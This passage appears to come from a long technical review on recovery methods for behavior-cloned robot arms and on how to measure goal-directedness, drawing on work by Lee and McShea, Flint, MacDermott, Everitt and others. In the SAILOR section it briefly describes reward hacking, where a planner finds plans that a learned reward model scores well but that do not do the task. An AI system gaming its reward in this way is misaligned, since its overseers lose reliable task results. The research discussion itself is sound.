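$E(s)$ is the point for image $s$, $\eta$ is a scale factor, and $\bar\rho$ is the density rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The clone $\pi$ does most of the steering in familiar places, and the recovery policy does most of it in unfamiliar ones.

The task was to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one that never moved. Recovery raised success from 25% to 55% over 20 trials without any push, and from 10% to 70% when the researchers pushed the gripper in a random direction at the start. On a second task, pushing the cylinder across the table, recovery made almost no difference (success rates of 20% and 25%).

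The density network's only inputs are the first image of a run and whether the gripper is closed. If it were given the current image, it could infer the gripper's position and would treat any position as normal. But because it gets only the first image, the recovery policy still steers toward positions that suited the old arrangement if an object moves during the run.

Sometimes the object is out of place rather than the gripper. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) describes a system that moves the object back to the region it occupied in the demonstrations. The system estimates the density of the object's demonstrated positions and plans a movement toward higher density. It rescales the density's slope, which is nearly flat far from the demonstrated positions, so that the object doesn't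 move most slowly when it is furthest away. Another network trained by behavior cloning turns the planned object movement into arm commands. Its demonstrations use positions relative to the object, so a grasp learned on one side of the table works on the other.

They gave demonstrations on one part of the workspace and started the object elsewhere. The table gives task completion for both recovery methods:

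| Disturbance | Clone alone | Clone with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reichlin and colleagues: gripper pushed at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Gao and colleagues: T-shaped block on the undemonstrated side (simulated) | 10% | 93% |
| Gao and colleagues: square nut on the undemonstrated side (simulated) | 0% | 80% |
| Gao and colleagues: bottle in an undemonstrated area (real arm) | 0% | 70% |

In the bottle task, the system returns the bottle to a familiar area before the clone finishes the job, so this is path return applied to an object. The result would impress an observer who didn't know this, because the arm goes to a part of the table where nobody demonstrated anything, picks up the bottle, and gets it onto its plate. Gao and colleagues then recorded 100 such recoveries in each simulated task and trained the clone further on them. Running without the recovery system, the retrained clones completed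 80% and 76% of runs from the undemonstrated side. They were reproducing recoveries that a program had made. The method works only with rigid objects whose position and orientation the system can estimate.

### Supervising only the end of the plan

PARS, the method in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, builds the return into an ordinary policy with no extra data and no separate recovery policy. It applies to policies that predict a sequence of arm positions, here 20 steps or one second of motion. During training, PARS adds a random offset to the robot's sensed joint angles and gripper opening, and leaves the rest of the observation alone. The training loss is

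$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(o),\, \mathbf{a}\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big([f_\theta(\tilde o)]_{\text{late}},\, [\mathbf{a}]_{\text{late}}\big) \Big]$$

Here $o$ is the recorded observation, $\tilde o$ is the same observation with the offset, $\mathbf{a}$ is the demonstrated sequence, and "late" means the last 10 of the 20 steps. The first term is plain cloning. The second compares only the late steps of the plan with the demonstration.

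Suppose the offset puts the gripper 2 cm to the left of where it really was. The late positions can match the demonstration only if the first ten steps include an extra 2 cm to the right. No demonstrator ever made that movement, and the loss does not specify how the arm should make it. For a squared loss and small offsets of up to $\delta$ per sensor, the second term is approximately the ordinary error on the late steps plus

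$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\lVert J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ measures how much the late steps change when the sensed joint angles change. Training therefore makes the end of the plan nearly independent of where the arm starts. Ordinary noise augmentation also perturbs the input, but it keeps the demonstrated sequence as the target for all 20 steps, including the ones in which the arm should be correcting.

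The researchers tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated arm tasks from RLBench, with 100 demonstrations and 50 trials for each task. The table gives average success in percent:

| Policy | Plain cloning | Ordinary noise augmentation | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| Streaming flow | 49.8 | 46.7 | 61.6 |
| Transformer | 57.4 | 59.3 | 67.7 |
| Action-chunking transformer | 58.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 |
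| Diffusion | 47.6 | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| Diffusion, choosing the most typical of 32 plans | 53.5 | 56.7 | 60.2 |

PARS did at least as well as plain cloning on 42 to 48 of the 51 tasks, depending on the policy. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the PARS figure for each task comes from whichever training setting did best on it, which favors lucky results. Each policy also had only one random seed. The policies received exact object positions instead of camera images. Among policies that predict one action at a time, plain cloning succeeded 0.5% of the time on the same tasks, and Stable-BC, the best of five remedies for such policies, succeeded 9.8% of the time.

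To check that the gains came from recovery, the researchers collected states in which plain clones had strayed and measured how far each new plan stayed from the nearest demonstrated arm position. With PARS, four policies' plans ended closer to the demonstrations than they began. The two diffusion policies' plans still moved away, but much less than without PARS. This measures path return, because a plan counts as a recovery only if it gets closer to the demonstrated positions.

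PARS can fail in several ways. A large push may need more than ten steps to correct. The offset applies only to the robot's own sensors, so training includes no examples of a displaced cup. The correction is also unsupervised, so nothing in the loss keeps the robot from hitting an obstacle on the way back.

### Planning after a mistake

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent should be able to work out how to recover by itself. To do so, it must predict the consequences of its actions and judge which are better. The paper's system, SAILOR, learns a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current one and an action; a *reward model*, which scores states; and a *critic*, which estimates the total future score from a given state.

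At run time, SAILOR works in a loop:

1. A cloned diffusion policy, the base policy, proposes a plan of eight actions.
2. The planner draws random corrections to that plan, 256 at a time in the standard setup.
3. The world model predicts where each corrected plan would lead. The reward model scores the predicted states, and the critic estimates what would follow them.
4. The planner shifts its random draws toward the corrections that scored best, and repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
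5. The robot executes the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new observation, and starts again.

With $\Delta$ for the corrections, $z$ for the predicted states, and $k$ for the length of the plan, the planner looks for

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h R(z_{t+h}) + \gamma^k V(z_{t+k})\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward model, $V$ is the critic, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

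SAILOR trains on the demonstrations and the robot's own practice runs, without an expert watching. The base policy first practices alone, for about a fifth of the allowed practice. All three models then train on a mixture of practice and demonstrations, and the reward model learns to give high scores to states from the demonstrations and low scores to states from practice. Next, the robot practices with the planner on, and the models continue to learn. Periodically, the planner relabels recent practice states with the actions it would choose, and the base policy trains on those labels. This is DAgger with the planner as the expert, and it teaches the base policy to handle some of its old mistakes without planning.

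Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks with camera images, such as opening a door and picking up bread, with three random seeds and 50 trials per seed. It beat a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations on every task and at every dataset size, with especially large gaps when demonstrations were few. Cloning's success leveled off after about 100 demonstrations, and with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had, it still did worse. The comparison gives SAILOR an advantage, because only SAILOR could practice. Practice is easy in simulation, but on a real robot it takes time and breaks things.

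A method without a world model, which updated the diffusion policy directly against a learned reward, did worse even with five times as much practice. Searching harder can lead to *reward hacking*, where the planner finds plans that the reward model scores well but that don't do the task. Success did not fall, however, when the planner used eight times the usual number of samples.

In another test, they let the base policy fail, rewound the run to a point where it could still have succeeded, and handed control to SAILOR, which completed the task. This is stronger evidence of planning than a high success rate, because the planner had to find a better continuation from a state that the base policy's mistakes had produced. The test doesn't show whether SAILOR was trying to achieve the result or to resemble the expert, since on those tasks the expert's states lead to the result.

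### When someone moves the shelf

Suppose the shelf stood in the same place in every recording of the cup task, and someone moves it 30 cm to the right before the next run. Returning to the demonstrated path now carries the cup to the wrong place. PARS steers the end of each plan toward the demonstrated continuation, which leads to where the shelf was. The density method does the same, and it would also undo a correction. If a person pushed the gripper toward the new shelf, the recovery policy would pull it back, because no demonstrator had gone there. RECO, in its original form, would respond most sensibly. The agent would ask for help, because the shelf's position is part of the state and no demonstrated state has the shelf in the new place.

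A planner can do better, but only if the learned reward depends on the shelf. Consider two reward functions:

$$R_1 = -\,\text{distance from the cup to the old spot}, \qquad R_2 = -\,\text{distance from the cup to the shelf}$$

While the shelf stays fixed, the two rewards are equal in every recorded state and every practice run. If the shelf moves, a planner that maximizes $R_1$ puts the cup in midair where the shelf used to be, by whatever route it can find, while one that maximizes $R_2$ puts it on the shelf. Both planners seek an outcome, and they differ in which outcome the training data taught. More practice with the shelf in its new place might not help SAILOR. The demonstrations would still show only the old place, so the reward model could distinguish practice from demonstrations by the shelf's position alone, and its score might hardly depend on what the arm did with the cup.

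Recordings with the shelf in several places would rule out $R_1$. They would also help the simpler methods, because a plain clone can learn to steer by the shelf's position, at least between the positions it has seen. The planner has a clearer advantage when it must find a new route to a familiar destination, such as when a box blocks the demonstrated corridor.

Even then, SAILOR searches only among corrections to the base policy's plan, and a detour may need a very different plan. Jain and colleagues also describe their world model as accurate only near the states the expert and the learner have visited. If no box stood in the corridor during training, the model may predict that the arm will pass straight through the box.

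## Persistence under disturbance as a mark of having a goal

Someone watching a robot arm carry a cup can see how it moves and how it responds to a knock, but not whether a planner or a behavior-cloned policy is controlling it. Biologists and philosophers faced a similar problem in the mid-twentieth century, when they debated what makes living things seem goal-directed. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes this from the debate over whether animals are capable of goal-directed behavior. One proposal was that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and despite interference.

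### Persistence and plasticity

Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be flexible, changing its behavior in relation to its target. In 1953 Braithwaite proposed *plasticity*, the ability to move toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. By 1961 Ernest Nagel had combined plasticity with *persistence*, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and he returned to the subject in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo that can find its target ship from the south or the west, and that turns back toward the ship after the sound of passing whales draws it off course.

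Lee and McShea first describe persistence as returning to a trajectory, which for the cup arm would be path return. But their measure drops the trajectory. It depends only on whether each move brings the system nearer to the goal from wherever the disturbance has left it:

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1-R}$$

Here $N$ is the number of moves, $G$ is the number that reduce the distance to the goal, and $R$ is the fraction that would do so by chance. If 60 of the arm's 80 moves after a knock bring the cup closer to the shelf, and half would do so by chance, $P$ is 0.5. Random movement scores 0, and the score is 1 if every move brings the cup closer.

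To measure plasticity, they plot route length against starting distance and fit a line with slope $S$. The score is $Q = 1/S$. If every extra 10 cm of starting distance adds 20 cm to the route, $Q$ is 0.5.

Lee and McShea tried both measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical that attracts them. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, meaning about 52% of the half-second moves went the right way. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they placed the finish line. These figures may be too high, because they include only the bacteria that reached the line while the camera was recording. Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touch, 40 times. Persistence mostly ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and plasticity was 0.18. The two setups are too different to compare the species, but the results support Lee and McShea's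 conclusions that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity can vary separately. The bacteria also show that a system can head toward a target even when its movement looks almost random from one moment to the next.

Neither measure can establish that a system has a goal. Lee and McShea apply them to systems that people already agree are goal-directed, need to know where the goal is, and set no threshold. An arm that replays a recorded sequence of joint angles could score highly on persistence, because its motors pull it back toward the recorded path, which leads to the shelf, whereas an arm that goes around a box would score lower for every move that takes the cup away from the shelf. Measuring distance along the open route would fix this, but the observer would have to know the route.

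### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives a more general definition. An *optimizing system* tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it along the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with another positive number mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if their data were changed like this.

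Billiard balls in motion do not show this kind of persistence, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap also fails this test, because it keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back water that is already outside.

Flint applies the definition to the whole system, without first separating an agent from its surroundings. For the cup task, the system is the arm, the cup, the table and the shelf, and the basin contains every arrangement from which the cup ends up on the shelf. When the arm only replays joint angles, the basin includes many gripper positions but hardly any displacements of the cup. Path return adds arrangements that lead back to demonstrated states, and outcome-seeking adds others, such as a blocked corridor. The three cases differ in how many kinds of disturbance the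 system can absorb and how large those disturbances can be, which Flint calls *robustness*.

The observer still has to choose the target set. An arm that overcomes every obstacle to reach the shelf's old coordinates is just as much an optimizing system as one that follows the shelf when it moves.

Flint also considers *retargetability*, meaning that a tiny change can give the system a new target and leave it equally robust. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory can retarget it, but no comparably small change would make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. In a vision-language-action model, changing one word of the instruction may redirect the arm. This is weak evidence of outcome-seeking if the demonstrations included the new instruction, because the model may have learned a separate set of movements for each instruction.

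### Three objections

A ball in a bowl also persists under disturbance. If pushed, it rolls back to the bottom from any point on the sides, yet few people would say that it has a goal. According to Lee and McShea, Nagel held that goal-directedness depends on internal organization. Unlike a ball, a torpedo has parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation. In 1974 the biologist Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished systems that follow an internal program from systems that only obey natural laws. Flint instead accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system. A barrier in its path would stop the ball, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over.

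The bumped arm is a problem for Nagel's answer. The arm's low-level motor controller passes his test because its sensors and motors respond to one another to correct deviations. But the controller's goal is to reach the next commanded joint angle, whether or not the gripper is holding a cup. Internal feedback shows at most that some part of the arm has some goal. Flint's barrier is more useful here, because a motor controller pressing against a box does not search for a way around it.

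Another objection concerns goals that do not exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that neither could send back a signal to correct the searcher's course. His objection is to accounts that define goals by feedback from the goal, but it also applies to tests based on arrival. If someone has removed the shelf, an arm that seeks it will never arrive, and we cannot calculate persistence from its distance to the shelf.

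One way to test for a goal that can't be reached is to measure effort instead of success. Psychologists give people scrambled letters to rearrange into words, sometimes letters that form no word, and record how long they keep trying. Another way is to make the test conditional, so that an arm counts as seeking the shelf if it would reach the shelf when there is one. Effort alone is a poor sign of a goal in cloned policies. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a gripper kept lining up over a table leg, which could look like determination, but it was probably only copying demonstrations.

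A serious objection to treating persistence as a mark of having a goal is that almost any behavior fits some goal. A stone on a beach fits the goal of lying still, and a robot arm replaying recorded movements fits the goal of making exactly those movements. One defense is to consider only goals about effects on the world, which excludes goals about the system's own actions. Another is to penalize goals that take a long description. Neither defense rules out the goal of reaching the cup's old coordinates, which is simple and about the world.

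### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does not depend on recovery. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behavior. The paper represents a goal as a *utility function* $U$, which gives each outcome a number, and measures how well we can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues $U$.

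That requires a prediction for agents of every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, because any less random policy would build in an assumption that the goal does not justify. In tasks where the agent observes the full state, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a)}$$

where $Q_\beta(s,a)$ measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$ for an agent that will go on acting this way. For a single decision, it is simply the expected utility of the action. With $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more often. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the predictive success of the best such policy compared with random guessing among the $|A|$ available actions:

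$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Suppose a mouse has to go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth $-1$. The best prediction uses $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. The average log probability of this prediction is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because MEG does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from reliably preventing it.

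The same calculation works for an arm that can carry the cup to the left or the right, under two candidate goals:

| Situation and behavior | MEG for "cup on the left" | MEG for "cup on the shelf" |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf always on the left, arm goes left | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Shelf on either side equally often, arm always goes left | 0.69 | 0 |
| Shelf on either side equally often, arm goes to the shelf | 0 | 0.69 |

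While the shelf stays put, an arm that merely replays its movements gets the maximum MEG score for both goals. MEG can distinguish the goals only when the situations include a moved shelf, so it complements disturbance tests but cannot replace them. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score applies only to the situations in which it was measured and can change in others.

The simulations used a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square near a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. MEG fell as the agent chose more of its actions at random. For an optimal agent, MEG also fell when the goal area grew from one square to four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. This suggests that a narrow shelf would make a better test than a wide one in the cup task.

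Computing the measure requires trying out different policies in the same environment, which may be infeasible for complex systems. The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers, so a low score may mean only that the researcher left out the right one.

### Changed effects and unused abilities

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a technician rewired a robot arm so that the command for left moved it right, a controller that was an agent in this sense would change its commands. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could separate a system's real goals from spurious ones, which predict its behavior only in familiar conditions. But the method in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, and the researcher has to label by hand which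 variables describe how other variables work.

Whether a cloned arm can compensate for the rewiring depends on when it happens. If the arm is rewired before recording, the demonstrators will compensate and the clone will learn their new commands, so the demonstrators and the training process together have adapted. If it is rewired after training, the clone's parameters no longer change, and it can compensate only if it detects the reversal and has learned how to respond. Evidence that the arm itself pursues the outcome therefore has to come from disturbances introduced after training.

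Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address the problem that a system may fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal. They compare its performance with what its abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R_\pi$ is the system's actual reward, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the reward for acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the reward it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a robot arm gets a cup to the shelf 80% of the time when the cup starts on the floor, but only 20% of the time when the arm drops the cup on the floor during a run. If random movements never succeed, GD is 0.25. An arm that cannot pick up a cup from the floor at all has no such gap between ability and performance,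 so its failure after a drop counts as inability.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested language models, since superseded, in a text-based world of blocks. One task was to measure blocks with a noisy instrument, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The researchers estimated each model's measuring ability separately and used it to simulate how tall a tower the model should have built. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of the larger task, and most built shorter towers than their abilities allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. In another test, a tower collapsed during construction and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the main measure.

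The comparison assumes that the system can combine its separate skills, so that any shortfall reflects a failure to use them. This assumption is doubtful for arms trained by behavior cloning. After dropping a cup, the arm may be in a position that appears in no recording of either task, so it could fail because of covariate shift even if both skills work well alone. Everitt and colleagues also measure goal-directedness only toward the goal they assign, but a model that has learned to give short answers may be pursuing a different goal effectively.

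### The case that goal-directedness is not objective

All these measures depend on the researcher's choices. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, can search for the utility function that best predicts a system's behavior, but someone first has to specify which functions or outcomes to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such choices prevent any measure of goal-directedness from being objective.

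Their main argument is that behavior doesn't determine how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that reaches a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or later. Adding a condition to the description always produces another goal, often one that fits the observations equally well. For the cup arm, the possible goals include getting the cup onto this shelf, onto any shelf, or just off the table. The observer has to decide where to stop listing goals, and the score depends on that decision.

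The observer also chooses a model of the situation. MacDermott and colleagues' approach treats the agent as the only decision-maker. If two mice watch each other while looking for cheese, each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard consider such interaction normal in real settings, where AI systems deal with people and with one another.

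In their view, looking inside the system would not settle the matter, because different systems, and even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow can still be looking for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They also cite research suggesting that mice learn to track their progress through a task rather than represent its goal.

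Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it, not an underlying property of the system. They propose simulating agents in realistic surroundings and studying how their behavior develops, without first deciding what the agents want. Nagel had thought that goal-directed systems are organized differently from others, but he left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis or can depend on the observer's perspective.

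### What defenders of measurement can answer

Some of the objections are easy to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if there is no cheese, a mouse searching hard for it and a mouse wandering at random get the same MEG score of zero. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence, and when a mouse's choices cannot affect the outcome, its behavior provides no evidence about whether it wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that problems of this kind could easily be fixed. The two mice are less of a problem if the second follows fixed rules, because it is then part of the first one's surroundings. A disturbance test can meet this condition by scheduling the knocks in advance, so that the experimenter does not react to the arm.

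The classifier experiment is weak evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier may explain the failure, and running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed its task. Failure to read a goal from the weights also doesn't affect tests of behavior.

The argument about describing goals is harder to answer. Defenders can reply that many of the competing descriptions make different predictions. For example, an experimenter can swap the cup to test whether the arm's goal is to put that particular cup on the shelf or any cup. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible situation, choosing between them makes no practical difference. Having to choose a description also does not make the result arbitrary. Speed depends on the choice of reference frame, and people can measure it objectively once they have chosen one. The comparison is imperfect,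 because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and there are no similar rules for converting goal-directedness scores between different lists of goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and use them in suitable settings, so the practical disagreement is small and mostly concerns whether a score identifies a property of the system. Observers with opposing views of goals would still agree on whether the arm goes to the shelf's new position after someone moves it. "The arm seeks to put the cup on the shelf" can then be a testable claim that this goal predicts the arm's behavior better than specified alternatives over a specified range of disturbances. To test it, an experimenter has to choose disturbances for which the goal and the alternatives predict different behavior.

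## Designing a disturbance test that separates seeking from reproducing

The table gives the response each account predicts for the cup arm, assuming every recording shows the same route from the same spot on the table to the shelf.

| What the experimenter does | Trajectory replay | Path return | Outcome-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the gripper slightly, so that the cup would miss the shelf | Sends the same commands as without the push | Steers back to the demonstrated route | Steers to the shelf by the old route or a new one |
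| Lifts the gripper 5 cm over open table, which makes no difference to the result | Sends the same commands | Steers back down to the demonstrated route | Continues to the shelf from the new height |
| Moves the cup to a spot where no recording shows it | Closes the gripper on the old spot | Reaches for the old spot, or stalls | Picks up the cup from the new spot |
| Puts a box in the demonstrated corridor | Pushes the cup into the box | Pushes into the box, or backs up and tries the corridor again | Carries the cup around the box |
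| Changes the instruction mid-run from "shelf" to "tray" | Puts the cup on the shelf | Joins a demonstrated route to the tray, if there is one nearby | Carries the cup to the tray from wherever it is |
| Withdraws the instruction mid-run, so that the result becomes worthless | Puts the cup on the shelf | Puts the cup on the shelf, unless the recordings include canceled runs | Stops, if its goal depends on the instruction |

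A small push is the easiest disturbance to apply but the least informative. An arm that returns to the demonstrated path and an arm that seeks the outcome both get the cup to the shelf, and the motor controller can make even an arm that is only replaying the demonstration spring back. Blocking the demonstrated route with a box is more useful because following that route no longer gets the cup to the shelf. Two less obvious tests are to apply a push that doesn't interfere with the task and to make the result worthless. Researchers who study people and animals worked out the logic of both.

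### Corrections that people leave out

People hit their targets reliably, although no two of their movements are alike. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, explained this by proposing that people correct a deviation only if it interferes with the result. Scott's (2002) commentary on the theory repeats their simplest example, in which two slightly noisy signals have to add up to 2. If both are 1.1, the best response is to reduce both, but if one is 1.1 and the other 0.9, the sum is already right and the best response is to do nothing. A controller that tried to keep each signal at 1 would correct both in the second case, for no benefit.

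Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, derive the rule for a broad class of systems. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest expected cost still to come from state $x$. A deviation $\delta$ from the average movement is *redundant* if $V(x+\delta) = V(x)$. The best command is

$$u^* = -Z^{-1}B^{\top}\,\nabla V$$

where $B$ describes how commands move the body, and $Z$ combines the effort of a command with the cost of the noise it adds. Where the cost is flat, its gradient $\nabla V$ is zero, and so is the correction.

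Effort and noise make unnecessary corrections wasteful. In people, larger motor commands are noisier, so correcting a harmless deviation may introduce a harmful one. A robot arm with precise motors and no penalty for effort loses nothing by correcting every deviation, so its return to the demonstrated height is only weak evidence against outcome-seeking.

In one of Todorov and Jordan's experiments, people moved a hand through five targets, or through 21 targets spread along roughly the same path. With 21 targets, the hand's position varied more at the original targets and less midway between them. With five targets, then, people had been letting the hand vary where the task allowed it. To test the rival explanation, that people plan one trajectory and try to stick to it, Todorov and Jordan simulated controllers that tracked each condition's average path and speed. The five-target controller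 varied more overall because the movement was faster, but the controllers did not reproduce the change in where the variation occurred.

They found the same pattern in older data from eight people, who either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves on a table. For each block of ten trials, they subtracted the smallest variance along the middle of the path from the largest and divided by the average. This index was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves.

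These experiments measured natural variation. Later experiments pushed people's arms and found that they correct a push less when reaching for a wide target than for a narrow one. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* counts these later experiments as direct support for the principle, which it compares to steering a boat, where a gust matters more in a narrow channel than on the open sea. To study how people choose between plans in mid-movement, Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2014), in *Rapid Online Selection between Multiple Motor Plans*, put obstacles on either side of the direct path and pushed the arm on random trials, using four loads. They observed two strategies.

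The test compares a robot's responses to two pushes of equal size, one that threatens the result and one that doesn't. A robot replaying its actions corrects for neither push, one returning to a set path corrects for both, and one seeking the outcome corrects mainly for the harmful push.

Cloning complicates the comparison because a clone can inherit the selective pattern from its demonstrators. If they carry the cup at many heights and rarely correct the height, a faithful clone would leave a small lift uncorrected even without a goal of its own. The harmless push should therefore move the gripper to a height outside the recorded range, but from which the shelf is still easy to reach. An arm that returns to its path would then move back into the familiar range, while an outcome-seeking arm would have no need to.

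### Making the outcome worthless

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, which psychologists call a *goal-directed action*, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing, which they call a *habit*. The two look the same as long as the rat wants the food. *Outcome devaluation* separates them by making the food unappealing to the rat and then testing whether it still presses.

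Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food, by pairing eating with illness from lithium chloride injections. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats.

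The control group rules out the possibility that illness makes rats press less in general. Withholding the food matters because rats that received the spoiled food after pressing could have stopped for that reason alone, even if pressing was only a habit. Without food, the drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the rats had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

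A rat that keeps pressing after its food is devalued may have a habit, or the devaluation may have failed. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports that rats kept pressing at the usual rate while no food came. But they visited the food tray less often than the control rats, so the food had lost its value for them. Their pressing was habitual, even though their tray visits were not. Once pressing brought the devalued food again, rats that had received saline in place of the drug did press less, as expected if the food directly punished the habit.

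The effect also depends on what the animal has had a chance to learn. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse for half of them, to get a sugar solution. After the sugar was paired once with illness, the rats performed the action closest to the reward less, but the earlier action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again before the test reduced the earlier action too. A rat can therefore keep working for an outcome because it has not yet learned that it no longer wants it. For the cup arm, this suggests scoring reaching, carrying and placing separately.

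The drop also does not have to be complete. In experiments that Dickinson described in 1985, rats pressed less for a devalued food but did not stop. Butterfill (2022) concludes in *Lecture 02*, a handout for a philosophy course, that a habit and a goal-directed process can guide the same action at once. Dickinson also argued that long training produces habits because the animal no longer experiences a connection between changes in its behavior and changes in what it gets. Recordings that contain only successes lack a similar connection, because nothing the demonstrators varied changed the result. The parallel is loose, because a clone receives no reward during training.

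Adapting the test to a robot raises the question of what could lose its value, since a cloned arm has no appetite to spoil. In a vision-language-action model, the closest equivalent is the instruction, which the experimenter can withdraw while the arm is carrying the cup. Three checks from the animal experiments carry over:

1. *The change has to work somewhere.* If the experimenter gives the instruction to leave the cup alone before the run starts, the arm should leave it alone. Otherwise, carrying on later shows only that the model does not respond to those words.
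2. *An irrelevant change should have no effect.* In some runs the experimenter replaces the instruction with an equivalent one in different words. If that also stops the arm, the change of wording has disrupted the policy, much as illness might make a rat press less in general.
3. *The same subject should face both conditions.* In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse ate its fill of either the flavor it had worked for or another flavor before the test, and then had the other treatment on another occasion. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavor they had worked for.

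Withholding the food has no direct counterpart, since a policy with frozen parameters does not learn from the test.

If the arm stops when the instruction changes, that is evidence that the instruction guides it throughout the run, provided that no recording shows a canceled task. If the arm carries on, the result is harder to interpret, because it could be replaying recorded movements or seeking to get the cup onto the shelf regardless of the instruction. Only blocking the corridor or moving the cup can distinguish these two explanations, so the devaluation test is a poor choice if the experimenter can run only one test.

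### How much one result should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should move an observer. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the arm seeks the outcome, and $R$ the hypothesis that it only reproduces the demonstrations, by replay or path return. After a result $E$, the probability of $S$ is

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

Suppose the observer starts with no preference, so $P(S) = P(R) = 0.5$. The probabilities in the table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

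| Result | Probability if the arm seeks the outcome | Probability if it only reproduces | Probability of seeking, after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
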